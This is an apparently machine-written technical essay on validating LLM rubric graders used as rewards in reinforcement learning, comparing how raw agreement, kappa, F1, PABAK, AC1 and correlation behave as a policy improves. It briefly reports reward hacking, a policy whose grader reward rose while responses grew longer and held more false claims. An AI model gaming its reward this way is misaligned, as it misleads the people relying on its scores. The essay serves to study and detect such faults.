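# Choosing an agreement metric when validating graders on an improving policy

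## Rubric graders, expert labels and the table of verdicts

A rubric grader is a language model that checks another model's response against a list of written criteria and decides whether the response meets each one. Developers use such graders to train language models on open-ended tasks, such as giving medical advice, where no answer key or program can check the result. The verdicts become the reward in reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. Because the model learns whatever the grader rewards, even when the grader is wrong, developers often have human experts judge a sample of the same responses on the same criteria, and report how closely the grader matches them. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of judgements on which grader and expert give the same verdict. Another common measure,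 Cohen's kappa, rescales raw agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These figures become hard to interpret when a team runs the check twice. Suppose it saves one copy of the model (a checkpoint) early in training and another late, draws 1,000 judgements from each, and has experts label them all. Raw agreement between grader and experts rises from 85% on the early checkpoint to 89% on the late one, while kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.53. In this example, the grader makes mistakes on each kind of response at exactly the same rates as before, and only the mix of responses has changed. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from agreement that the grader improved a little, or from kappa that it got much worse.

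### From a rubric to an update

Researchers call the model in training the policy. A round of training begins with a prompt, and each prompt usually has a rubric of its own. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 prompts in medicine and science, with a reference answer to work from. Each criterion got a weight by category: 1.0 if essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional, and 0.9 for a "pitfall", meaning an error the response should avoid. The policy, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. (A variant in which the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating did best in their tests. It leaves no verdicts on single criteria to compare with an expert's, though.)

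The verdicts then have to become one number. Adding up the points of the satisfied criteria is a common way to do it, according to *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which objects that quite different patterns of verdicts can end up with the same total. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version that also handles undesirable properties. Write g = 1 if the grader finds that a criterion holds for the response and g = 0 if not, and let w be the criterion's weight, negative for something undesirable. The reward is

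R = [ Σ(w > 0) w × g + Σ(w < 0) |w| × (1 − g) ] / Σ |w|

where the first sum runs over the desirable criteria, the second over the undesirable ones, and the denominator over all of them. The result lies between 0 and 1. Take a medical prompt with three criteria: "states the correct dose" (weight 5), "explains when to see a doctor" (weight 3) and "contains a false claim" (weight −2). A response that gives the dose, leaves out the doctor and makes no false claim earns 5 + 0 + 2 points out of 10, a reward of 0.7. With a false claim in it, the reward drops to 0.5.

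A reward of 0.7 means little alone, because some prompts are easier than others. Both of these studies train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that compares each response only with the other responses to the same prompt. If the prompt group has G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

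The advantage is the response's reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four responses to the medical prompt earn 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Here the verdict on the false claim alone determines whether each response becomes more or less likely, so a wrong verdict can move the policy in the wrong direction.

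If all four responses earned 0.7, every difference from the mean would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, gives the formula with a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in that case. It also describes the variants DAPO, which discards such groups, and Dr. GRPO, which omits the standard deviation. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, dividing by the standard deviation also makes the advantages larger when nearly all answers to a question are right, or nearly all wrong, because the standard deviation is then small.

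### What counts as a pass

The (1 − g) term in the reward formula is easy to overlook, and it causes much confusion in validation data. Mahmoud and colleagues instruct their graders to return "true" for a criterion such as "is overly verbose" only when the response is too verbose. A good response therefore gets "not met" on that criterion, and the (1 − g) term converts that verdict into points. Other teams word such criteria positively instead. Gunjal and colleagues phrase a pitfall as "The response avoids misinformation", so that meeting it adds to the score, and *V-Rubrics* (2026) does the same. *MetaRubric* (2026) gives each criterion a binary reference value that determines whether its score is reversed.

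In all these cases, a pass can be defined as the outcome that earns reward. That outcome is "met" for "states the correct dose" and "not met" for "contains a false claim". A grader that overlooks a false claim therefore gives a false pass, although a standard statistics package would count its raw verdict of "not met" as a false negative. Comparing error rates across papers requires first checking which convention each paper uses, because the same mistake can be called a false positive in one and a false negative in another.

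### The table of verdicts

Each judgement falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the expert and the grader each pass or fail the response on that criterion. Here are the counts for the opening example.

| | Early: grader passes | Early: grader fails | Late: grader passes | Late: grader fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 450 | 50 | 810 | 90 |
| Expert fails | 100 | 400 | 20 | 80 |

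We treat the expert's verdict as the truth. This is a simplification, because experts also disagree with each other, but the definitions need a fixed reference. All the quantities below are computed directly from the four counts.

| Quantity | Definition | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, π | share of all judgements that the expert passes | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Grader pass rate, q | share of all judgements that the grader passes | 0.55 | 0.83 |
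| Sensitivity | share of true passes that the grader passes | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | share of true failures that the grader fails | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Youden's J | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Raw agreement | share of all judgements where the verdicts match | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Fail-verdict precision | share of the grader's fail verdicts that are right | 0.89 | 0.47 |

Sensitivity is calculated only on true passes and specificity only on true failures, and here neither changes between the checkpoints. One minus sensitivity is the false-fail rate (10% of true passes), and one minus specificity is the false-pass rate (20% of true failures). J combines the two and is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend converting J to the more familiar scale of balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1) / 2 and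 equals 0.85 at both checkpoints.

Fail-verdict precision changes the most. On the early checkpoint, 400 of the grader's 450 fail verdicts are right. On the late one, only 80 of 170 are, so more than half are wrong. Precision drops because there are far more good responses for the grader to fail by mistake and far fewer bad ones for it to catch, not because the grader is stricter.

Some published error figures are easy to misread for the same reason. Mahmoud and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini, as a grader of medical responses, reached 82.9% agreement with a panel of stronger models, with 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. The three figures add up to 100%, so the last two are shares of all judgements, not rates within a class. In the example above, the grader passes one failure in five both early and late, but false passes fall from 10% of all judgements to 2%. A reader who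 took those shares for false-pass rates would wrongly conclude that the grader had become five times less likely to pass a failure.

*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reviews 24 recent papers on language-model judges and finds that they often omit information needed to interpret their agreement statistics. It recommends reporting the four counts, or at least precision and recall, partly because raw agreement and kappa stay the same if the two kinds of error trade places. For example, swapping the 50 and the 100 in the earlier table turns a lenient grader into a strict one without changing either statistic.

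The table also ties the grader's pass rate to the true one. A pass verdict comes either from a true pass that the grader recognised or from a true failure that it let through, so

q = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the "classical misclassification relationship". For the late checkpoint, it gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, as in the table. Solving it for π gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It can also be rearranged as q = (1 − specificity) + J × π, a straight line with slope J. Collot and colleagues use this form to show that a grader shrinks real differences to J times their size. In the example, the policy improved by 40 percentage points, but the grader measured an improvement of 28.

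The grader overstates the pass rate on the early checkpoint (0.55 against 0.50) but understates it on the late one (0.83 against 0.90). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the error changes direction when the true pass rate equals the false-pass rate divided by the sum of the two error rates, which here is 0.2 / 0.3, or about 67%. Below that point the grader makes more false passes than false fails, and above it more false fails than false passes.

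### Why the pass rate rises

Training raises π more or less by design. The reward is a weighted share of passes, and the update favours responses with higher reward. As long as the grader does better than guessing, the responses it passes more often will tend to be ones an expert would also pass more often.

As a policy improves, raw verdicts on criteria with negative weight move in the opposite direction from the others. The policy makes fewer false claims, so "contains a false claim" drifts towards rarely met, while "states the correct dose" drifts towards nearly always met. Pooling the raw verdicts can hide these changes, which is the practical argument for the pass convention. Suppose half the criteria in a rubric set are desirable and go from 50% met to 90%, while the other half are undesirable and go from 50% met to 10%. The pooled raw verdicts are 50% met at both checkpoints, so a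 team might conclude that the make-up of its sample had not changed. If the team counts passes instead, both halves go from 50% to 90%.

In actual runs, pass rates don't always rise evenly across criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted rubric items by whether they reward the presence of something or penalise an undesirable property. Over training, the satisfaction rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the presence items but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the others, and the responses grew longer and contained more incorrect claims. The overall pass rate still rose because presence items carried 90.2% of the rubric weight. Since π can rise for the whole rubric while staying flat or falling for the criteria that guard against errors, a team should look at the two groups separately.

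The grader's pass rate can also rise faster than the true one. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained against GPT-4o-mini, the reward from that grader rose steeply, while the reward from their reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rose much less and then levelled off. Fixed error rates cannot produce this, because the slope J is never more than 1, so q would gain at most as much as π. The grader's error rates must have changed during the run, at least as measured against that panel, which is made up of models and not human experts.

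### What a validation number is for

People compute agreement with experts for different purposes, and a statistic that suits one purpose can mislead in another. One purpose is certification, which means deciding whether a grader is good enough to use at all. *Rubricon* (2026) checked its grader for this purpose against expert labels on more than 3,400 pairs of a response and a criterion. It also found that GPT-5 mini agreed with itself on 97.2% of criteria over eight repeated runs, which suggests little noise but doesn't rule out mistakes the grader makes every time. Certification often uses responses from a model other than the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their graders against experts on responses by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and they note that this supports the graders' general competence more than their accuracy on the policy's own outputs.

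Comparing graders means choosing among candidates on the same sample. In an example from Collot and colleagues, 8.3% of 1,000 responses violate a policy. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and correctly clears 85% of the rest; Judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. B has higher raw agreement (0.90 against 0.85), but A has higher J (0.61 against 0.49). The make-up of the sample affects which judge scores higher, but it is the same for both. Gunjal and colleagues instead compared graders by how often each scored a preferred answer above a deliberately altered version of it.

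From here on, the main concern is monitoring one grader over training. The grader stays fixed while the sample changes, so the team has to tell a change in the grader's behaviour from a change in what it is grading. Certifying the grader at the start is not enough. *DeepSeekMath* warned that an old reward model may no longer be sufficient to supervise the current policy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that applying one set of measured error rates to two models can bias the comparison between them if the judge errs at different rates on each. The same applies to two checkpoints of a policy. Gupta and Joshi therefore ask researchers to report false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, but almost all the error rates in their survey come from fixed sets of outputs.

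## Raw agreement, kappa and F1 as the pass rate rises

A team that monitors its grader first needs to know how the agreement statistics would change as the pass rate rises if the grader stayed the same. Simple algebra gives the exact answer for raw agreement, kappa and F1.

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. It fails 5% of good responses and passes 20% of bad ones, so it errs on the lenient side, and its J is 0.75. Both error rates stay fixed while the policy's pass rate rises from 50% to 98%.

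| Pass rate, π | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader pass rate, q | 0.575 | 0.800 | 0.913 | 0.935 |
| Raw agreement | 0.875 | 0.920 | 0.943 | 0.947 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| F1 for passes | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| F1 for failures | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

F1 combines precision and recall for one verdict class, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes. For the same grader, raw agreement is highest in the last column, where kappa and macro-F1 are lowest.

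### Raw agreement

Raw agreement is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common passes and failures are:

raw agreement = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

When training turns a failure into a pass, it replaces a judgement that this grader gets right 80% of the time with one that it gets right 95% of the time, so raw agreement rises by 0.15 points for each point of π. Agreement rises with π when sensitivity is higher than specificity and falls when it is lower. A strict grader with the two rates swapped (sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.95) has the same J and the same starting agreement of 0.875, but over the same run its agreement falls to 0.830, 0.808 and 0.803. A team that treated raw agreement as a measure of quality would conclude that the lenient grader had improved by seven points and the strict one had lost seven, although neither had changed.

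Late in training, raw agreement is close to sensitivity alone, because hardly any failures are left. If the lenient grader starts passing 60% of failures instead of 20%, its agreement at a pass rate of 0.98 drops from 0.947 to 0.939, still well above the 0.875 it had at the start. A grader that passes everything without reading it would score higher than either, at 0.98.

### Kappa

Kappa begins with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if they gave verdicts at random, each keeping their own pass rate. Both would pass a response with probability πq and both would fail it with probability (1 − π)(1 − q), so

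chance agreement = πq + (1 − π)(1 − q)

κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The lenient grader's chance agreement rises from 0.50 at a pass rate of 0.50 to 0.918 at a pass rate of 0.98. At the higher pass rate, its agreement can exceed chance by at most 8.2 percentage points, and it exceeds chance by 2.9.

Writing kappa in terms of the error rates takes one step. Because q is itself a mixture of what the grader does on passes and on failures, sensitivity exceeds q by (1 − π)J, and specificity exceeds 1 − q by πJ. Putting both into the numerator gives 2π(1 − π)J, and therefore

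κ = 2π(1 − π)J / [π(1 − q) + q(1 − π)]

The numerator shrinks towards zero as π approaches 1, whatever the value of J. Another form makes the cause of the fall easier to see. Write o for the odds of a pass, π / (1 − π), and divide top and bottom by π(1 − π):

κ = 2J / [1 + J + (false-fail rate × o) + (false-pass rate / o)]

At a pass rate of 0.98, the odds are 49 to 1, and the formula gives 1.5 / (1.75 + 2.45 + 0.004), or 0.36. The largest term in the denominator, 2.45, is the 5% false-fail rate multiplied by 49. The false-pass rate accounts for only the 0.004 term, though it also affects kappa through J. Halving the false-pass rate from 20% to 10% would raise kappa from 0.36 to 0.40, while halving the false-fail rate from 5% to 2.5% would raise it to 0.52. If kappa is low late in training, the more likely reason is therefore that the grader's occasional mistakes on good responses outnumber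 the real failures, rather than that the grader is missing failures.

The same form shows that kappa peaks when the odds of a pass equal the square root of the ratio of the false-pass rate to the false-fail rate, and falls as the pass rate rises further. For the lenient grader that is √(0.20 / 0.05) = 2, or a pass rate of two thirds, where kappa reaches 0.77. The table has the same kappa at pass rates of 0.50 and 0.80 because they lie on opposite sides of this peak. The strict grader's kappa peaks at a pass rate of one third, so it falls through the entire run, from 0.75 to 0.59, 0.27 and 0.13. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) plots kappa for two evaluators whose sensitivity and specificity are all equal, and finds that the problem becomes evident above a prevalence of 60%. That threshold doesn't apply to a grader whose two error rates differ.

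### F1 and macro-F1

In the terms used here, the two F1 scores are

F1 for passes = 2π × sensitivity / (π + q)

F1 for failures = 2(1 − π) × specificity / [(1 − π) + (1 − q)]

Suppose experts label 10,000 judgements at a pass rate of 0.98. The lenient grader correctly passes 9,310 responses and correctly fails 160, but it incorrectly fails 490 good responses and passes 40 bad ones. Its recall on failures is still 160 out of 200, or 0.80, but its precision is 160 out of 650, about 0.25, so F1 for failures is 0.38. F1 for passes is 0.97. The whole decline in macro-F1 therefore comes from the failure class, and as with kappa, the main cause is the false fails. As π approaches 1, F1 for failures approaches zero and macro-F1 approaches 0.49, even though the grader still catches four in five failures.

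If a paper reports F1 without naming the positive class, readers can't tell whether it should rise or fall. In this example, F1 rises from 0.88 to 0.97 if the positive class is "pass" and falls from 0.86 to 0.38 if it is "violation". Rao and Callison-Burch point out that F1 ignores one cell of the table and changes when the two labels are swapped, whereas raw agreement and kappa do neither. Pooling raw verdicts instead of passes makes this problem worse.

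Powers (2012), in *The Problem with Kappa*, argued that accuracy, precision, recall and F-measure are not meaningful for comparing algorithms unless the researcher controls for both prevalence (the true rate of positives) and bias (the rate at which the algorithm predicts positives). In a training run both rates move together, so neither is controlled.

### The two kappa paradoxes

In 1990 the medical statisticians Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two ways in which kappa seemed to contradict common sense. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates them with tables of 100 cases each. In the versions below, the first rater is the expert and the second is the grader.

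| | Both pass | Only expert passes | Only grader passes | Both fail | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sample | 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Mostly passes | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Similar pass rates | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Different pass rates | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

The upper pair shows the prevalence paradox. Raw agreement is 0.85 in both samples, but kappa is less than half as large when nearly everything passes. The lower pair shows the bias paradox. Raw agreement is again the same in both samples, but kappa is twice as large when the raters' pass rates differ widely (60% and 30%) as when they are close (60% and 70%).

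Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed two indices in 1993 that separate these effects. The prevalence index is the share of cases that both raters pass minus the share that both fail. The bias index is the share that only the first rater passes minus the share that only the second passes, which for an expert and a grader equals π − q. Writing A for raw agreement, PI for the prevalence index and BI for the bias index,

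κ = (2A − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

With A fixed, a larger prevalence index lowers kappa and a larger bias index raises it. For the second row of the table, PI is 0.75 and BI is 0.05, so the formula gives 0.14 / 0.44 = 0.32. In the lenient grader's run, the prevalence index rises from 0.075 to 0.915 while the bias index stays within 0.075 of zero, so almost all of the fall in kappa comes from the prevalence effect.

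These examples hold raw agreement constant, whereas the fixed-grader series holds the error rates constant. In the balanced sample, the grader passes 6 of the 51 items the expert failed, about 12%. In the sample of mostly passes, it passes 5 of 10. The grader is worse at recognising failures in that sample, so part of the drop in kappa from 0.70 to 0.32 reflects worse grading. A grader with the balanced sample's error rates would have a kappa of 0.42 at a pass rate of 90%, so the change in the sample accounts for most of the drop.

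The lower pair looks less paradoxical for the same reason. J is 0.13 for the raters with similar pass rates and 0.29 for the others, so kappa ranks the two in the order their error rates suggest.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* contains a more recent example of the same slip. Two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes (88%), 52 of them "yes" and one "no", and kappa was 0.18. To isolate the effect of prevalence and bias, the paper keeps the seven disagreements and rebalances the agreed cases to 27 "yes" and 26 "no", which raises kappa to 0.77. But the original examiners had shown almost no ability to agree on a "no", since they agreed on only one and disagreed about seven eyes, while in the rebalanced data they agree on 26. A team that uses this method to argue that its own low kappa is "only prevalence" could explain away a grader that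 can't recognise failures.

### Two repairs: PABAK and AC1

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin also proposed a repaired statistic, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. Setting both indices to zero in the formula above leaves

PABAK = 2 × raw agreement − 1

PABAK is the kappa that a perfectly balanced table with the same raw agreement would have, so it is raw agreement on a different scale.

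Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, took a different route. His coefficient, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different term for chance. Let m be the average of the two raters' pass rates, (π + q) / 2. Then

AC1 = [A − 2m(1 − m)] / [1 − 2m(1 − m)]

As the pass rate approaches 100%, kappa's chance term grows towards 1, while AC1's shrinks from 0.5 towards zero, so AC1 ends up close to raw agreement. The next table applies both repairs to the lenient grader and its strict mirror image.

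| Pass rate, π | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient grader: PABAK | 0.750 | 0.840 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Lenient grader: AC1 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Strict grader: PABAK | 0.750 | 0.660 | 0.615 | 0.606 |
| Strict grader: AC1 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

PABAK and AC1 both change as the pass rate rises, even when the grader's behavior stays the same. For the lenient grader, both rise while kappa falls. For the strict grader, PABAK falls along with raw agreement, while AC1 dips and then returns to its starting value.

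A bigger problem for this purpose is that PABAK and AC1 barely depend on how a grader handles failures once failures are rare. At a pass rate of 0.98, if the lenient grader begins to pass 60% of failures instead of 20%, its AC1 falls only from 0.94 to 0.93 and its PABAK from 0.894 to 0.878, while its kappa halves from 0.36 to 0.18. The grader that passes everything has a kappa of 0, but its PABAK of 0.96 and AC1 of 0.98 are both higher than the lenient grader's, even when the lenient grader catches 80% of failures.

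A table in Shankar and Bangdiwala shows this. Two raters both pass 90 cases out of 100, and each fails five that the other passes, so they never agree on a failure. Kappa is −0.05, PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89. Bangdiwala's B, which they recommend, compares the squared counts of agreement with the products of the raters' totals, and it is 0.895. Shankar and Bangdiwala consider it an advantage that AC1 and B both stay near the raw agreement of 0.90. That makes sense if the aim is to describe how often two raters agree. For a reward grader it is a bad property, because someone reading 0.89 could not tell that the grader had missed every failure the expert found.

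Gwet designed AC1 to behave this way. He accepted that an agreement statistic should depend on prevalence, and objected only to the direction kappa moves. If raters are better at recognising positives than negatives, he argued, their reliability should be higher in a population full of positives. In his example, two raters each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and agree 82% of the time at every prevalence. As prevalence goes from 0.50 to 0.99, kappa falls from 0.64 to 0.07 and AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.78. He found kappa's behaviour difficult to explain, since at a prevalence of 100% it gives two good raters a reliability of zero. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, compare the basic properties of the two coefficients and reject replacing kappa with AC1. The chance terms alone are a reason to agree with them. AC1 subtracts 2m(1 − m), the probability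 that two random verdicts with pass rate m will differ, whereas kappa subtracts the probability that they will match.

### Whether kappa ought to fall

Some statisticians don't think kappa needs to be corrected for prevalence. Werner Vach took this position in a 2005 paper, "The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter". On this view, kappa should depend on prevalence because cases are harder to tell apart when nearly all of them are alike. When 98 responses in 100 are good, a grader that fails 2% of responses at random will agree with the expert 96% of the time. A grader has to be very accurate to improve much on that, so a statistic meant to measure the improvement should come out low.

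Epidemiology offers some support. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* (1988) considers studies that estimate an odds ratio, such as how much more common an exposure is among the sick than among the healthy. Errors in measuring the exposure pull that estimate towards "no effect". The paper relates kappa to the size of this pull and concludes that, under certain circumstances, kappa can indicate whether the estimate is unbiased, and so says something about validity as well as reliability. If the same holds for a grader, then a low kappa in a uniform sample reflects a real loss. The error rates are unchanged, but they do more damage. (Kappa's close relative phi, the correlation between the two sets of verdicts, has a more direct connection to training.)

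I find the defence convincing as an account of what kappa measures, which is how a grader performs on a particular population. A team can fairly use kappa to say that the grader's verdicts separate good responses from bad ones less well on the late checkpoint than on the early one, or to compare two graders on the same sample.

The defence doesn't justify concluding that the grader has changed. To check for a change, a team can put the error rates it measured early and the late pass rate into the formula, which gives the kappa an unchanged grader would have. For the lenient grader at a pass rate of 0.98, the team should expect a kappa near 0.36, and an observed kappa of 0.18 would suggest that something has gone wrong. It wouldn't identify the fault, because kappa falls to 0.18 if the false-pass rate rises from 20% to 60% or if the false-fail rate rises from 5% to 12%. The first fault rewards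 the policy for more of its failures, while the second denies it reward for more of its good work.

Fixed kappa thresholds are also unreliable when the pass rate changes. A common scale from Landis and Koch labels values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair". The lenient grader drops from "substantial" to "fair" as the pass rate rises, even though the grader itself doesn't change. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a teaching text that reproduces the scale, treats it as only a guide and warns that kappa depends on the proportions of subjects truly in each category. It would be better to compare the grader's kappa with the kappa between two experts on the same late sample. Gwet's calculation suggests that the experts' kappa will also be low, since his two raters, right 90% of the time on each class, reach only 0.39 at a prevalence of 90%.

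### What published validations report

Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the 24 papers in their audit by the kind of judgement each deals with. Their table lists 11 mainly under graded scores, such as ratings from 1 to 5, seven under pairwise comparisons, and only three under binary verdicts, the kind that rubric graders produce. One of those three, CheckEval, asks binary checklist questions but then reports correlations between the aggregated scores. Someone validating a rubric grader therefore has few precedents to copy, and the methods used in the larger groups don't transfer well. For example, papers on graded scores often report several correlation coefficients side by side, but Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are equal on binary verdicts, so reporting all three adds no independent confirmation.

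The audit also found that papers almost never present how they handle ties, refusals and "cannot assess" verdicts as a deliberate choice, although this alone can change the result. In a worked example with 100 judgements, Rao and Callison-Burch get a raw agreement of 0.71 and a kappa of 0.42 when they drop every case that either side declined to assess. Counting "cannot assess" as "unmet" gives 0.70 and 0.39, and keeping it as a third category gives 0.60 and 0.37.

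The recommendation to report raw agreement together with kappa is sound for a single sample. A series of checkpoints also needs the pass rate π reported, because without it a reader can't tell whether a fall in kappa is just what the rising pass rate would be expected to produce.

The handling of ties probably also explains much of the gap between kappa and exact match in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 language-model judges from nine providers in about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, where experts labelled pairwise comparisons "A", "B" or "tie", every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below its exact match with the experts. The paper calls this "kappa deflation" and attributes it to chance agreement. According to the paper, chance agreement is about one third with three balanced labels, and 85% exact match then "corresponds" to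 a kappa near 0.48.

That arithmetic doesn't work. From the definition of kappa, the gap between raw agreement and kappa is

A − κ = (1 − A) × chance agreement / (1 − chance agreement)

With 85% agreement and chance agreement of one third, kappa is about 0.78, so correcting for chance explains only 7.5 points of the gap. The rest may come from how the two metrics treat ties. Norman and colleagues calculate exact match only on comparisons where the human label is not a tie, but they mention no such exclusion for kappa, so it appears to include ties. If it does, and chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 implies that judges and experts agree on only about 65% of all comparisons. Roughly 20 points of the gap would then come from including ties and 17 from correcting for chance, so the full gap would not measure how much raw agreement overstates a judge's performance.

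The same study also includes something close to a controlled experiment on prevalence. RewardBench consists of pairs in which one response is known to be better, and the standard loading code always puts the better one in position A. Every correct label is therefore "A", which is equivalent to a pass rate of 100%. Norman and colleagues report that kappa is 0.000 for every judge under that ordering. After they randomised the positions, kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898 across the 21 judges. The responses were the same, but the correct labels were now evenly split between A and B. Norman and colleagues nevertheless recommend kappa as the headline figure for reliability. That may suit a benchmark with a fixed label mix, but the label mix changes during a training run.

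HealthBench, OpenAI's rubric benchmark of medical conversations, uses macro-F1 to compare its grader's verdicts with those of physicians. Macro-F1 is sensible there because it gives the rarer verdict equal weight and every candidate grader is tested on the same responses. A team that recomputes it on its own checkpoints should expect macro-F1 to fall by roughly 20 points as the policy improves, as in the bottom row of the first table.

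## Correlation and pairwise accuracy as responses become alike

Many graders give scores instead of verdicts, such as a rating from 1 to 10 or the weighted total of a rubric. A team can correlate these scores with the experts' scores, or measure pairwise accuracy, which is how often the grader prefers the same response in a pair as the experts do. Neither formula includes the pass rate, which causes problems for kappa, but both measures depend on how much the responses differ in quality, and training can shrink those differences. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that the policy may collapse into a few near-identical responses, or that its responses may converge to similar quality.

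### How a smaller spread lowers the correlation

Take a grader whose score is the response's true quality plus random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, however good or bad the response is. If true quality has a standard deviation of σ, the scores have a standard deviation of √(σ² + 0.5²), because independent variances add up. The covariance of quality and score is σ², since the noise contributes nothing to it. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

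r = σ / √(σ² + 0.5²)

If quality and noise both follow normal distributions, pairwise accuracy depends only on r. For two responses drawn at random, the difference in quality and the difference in score also have correlation r, and they have the same sign with probability

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

Here π is the circle constant, about 3.14, and not the pass rate.

| Standard deviation of true quality | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
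|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of grader noise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation, r | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The grader's noise is the same in all three columns, but it is half the spread of quality in the first column and twice the spread in the last. The correlation can fall even when the grader improves. If the noise shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3 while the spread of quality shrinks from 1 to 0.25, the correlation drops from 0.89 to 0.64.

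The table treats expert scores as exact. If they also contain half a point of independent noise, the correlations become 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20, which are lower and fall faster than those in the table.

The assumption of normal noise also fails near the top of real rating scales, because they have a ceiling. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts and found that their ratings bunched near the top of the scale and often tied. When a judge rated the same response ten times, at least one in five ratings differed from the most frequent one. Noise can also depend on quality. In machine translation, one earlier study found that automatic metrics distinguish better among good translations than among bad ones. The same pattern in a grader would slow the fall in correlation as a policy improves. The table is therefore a baseline for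 an unchanged grader rather than a forecast for any particular run.

### Exams, then translation systems

Psychometricians call this effect range restriction. *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations* (Sackett, Lievens and colleagues, 2007) reports that Karl Pearson published formulas to correct for it in 1903. The usual setting is an entrance exam. A college can correlate exam marks with later grades only for the students it admitted, who are more alike than the applicants were, so the correlation understates how useful the exam is. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge a selection exam by how well it orders the people it selected.

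In *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality*, Tighe, McManus and colleagues (2010) simulated 10,000 candidates sitting the same exam repeatedly. Marks from the first two sittings correlated at 0.897. When only the 1,565 candidates who passed the first sitting took the exam two more times, their marks from those two sittings correlated at 0.704. A common standard for high-stakes exams is at least 0.8, so the same exam would have met the standard with all the candidates but missed it with only those who had passed.

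The standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in a candidate's mark, barely changed (3.07 percentage points in the full group and 3.18 among those who passed). Tighe and colleagues found a similar pattern in the written exams for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians, where only those who pass Part 1 may sit Part 2. Part 2 had lower reliability than Part 1 on average (0.80 against 0.91) but a slightly smaller standard error (3.09 points against 3.20).

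The equivalent for a grader is the standard deviation of the difference between its score and the expert's, which is 0.5 in every column of the table above. This includes any noise in the experts' scores. It also stays the same if the grader scores every response too high by the same amount, so a team should report the average difference as well.

A team that has only correlations can still work out what to expect. If u is the late spread of true quality divided by the early spread, an unchanged grader's correlation should go from r to

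u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

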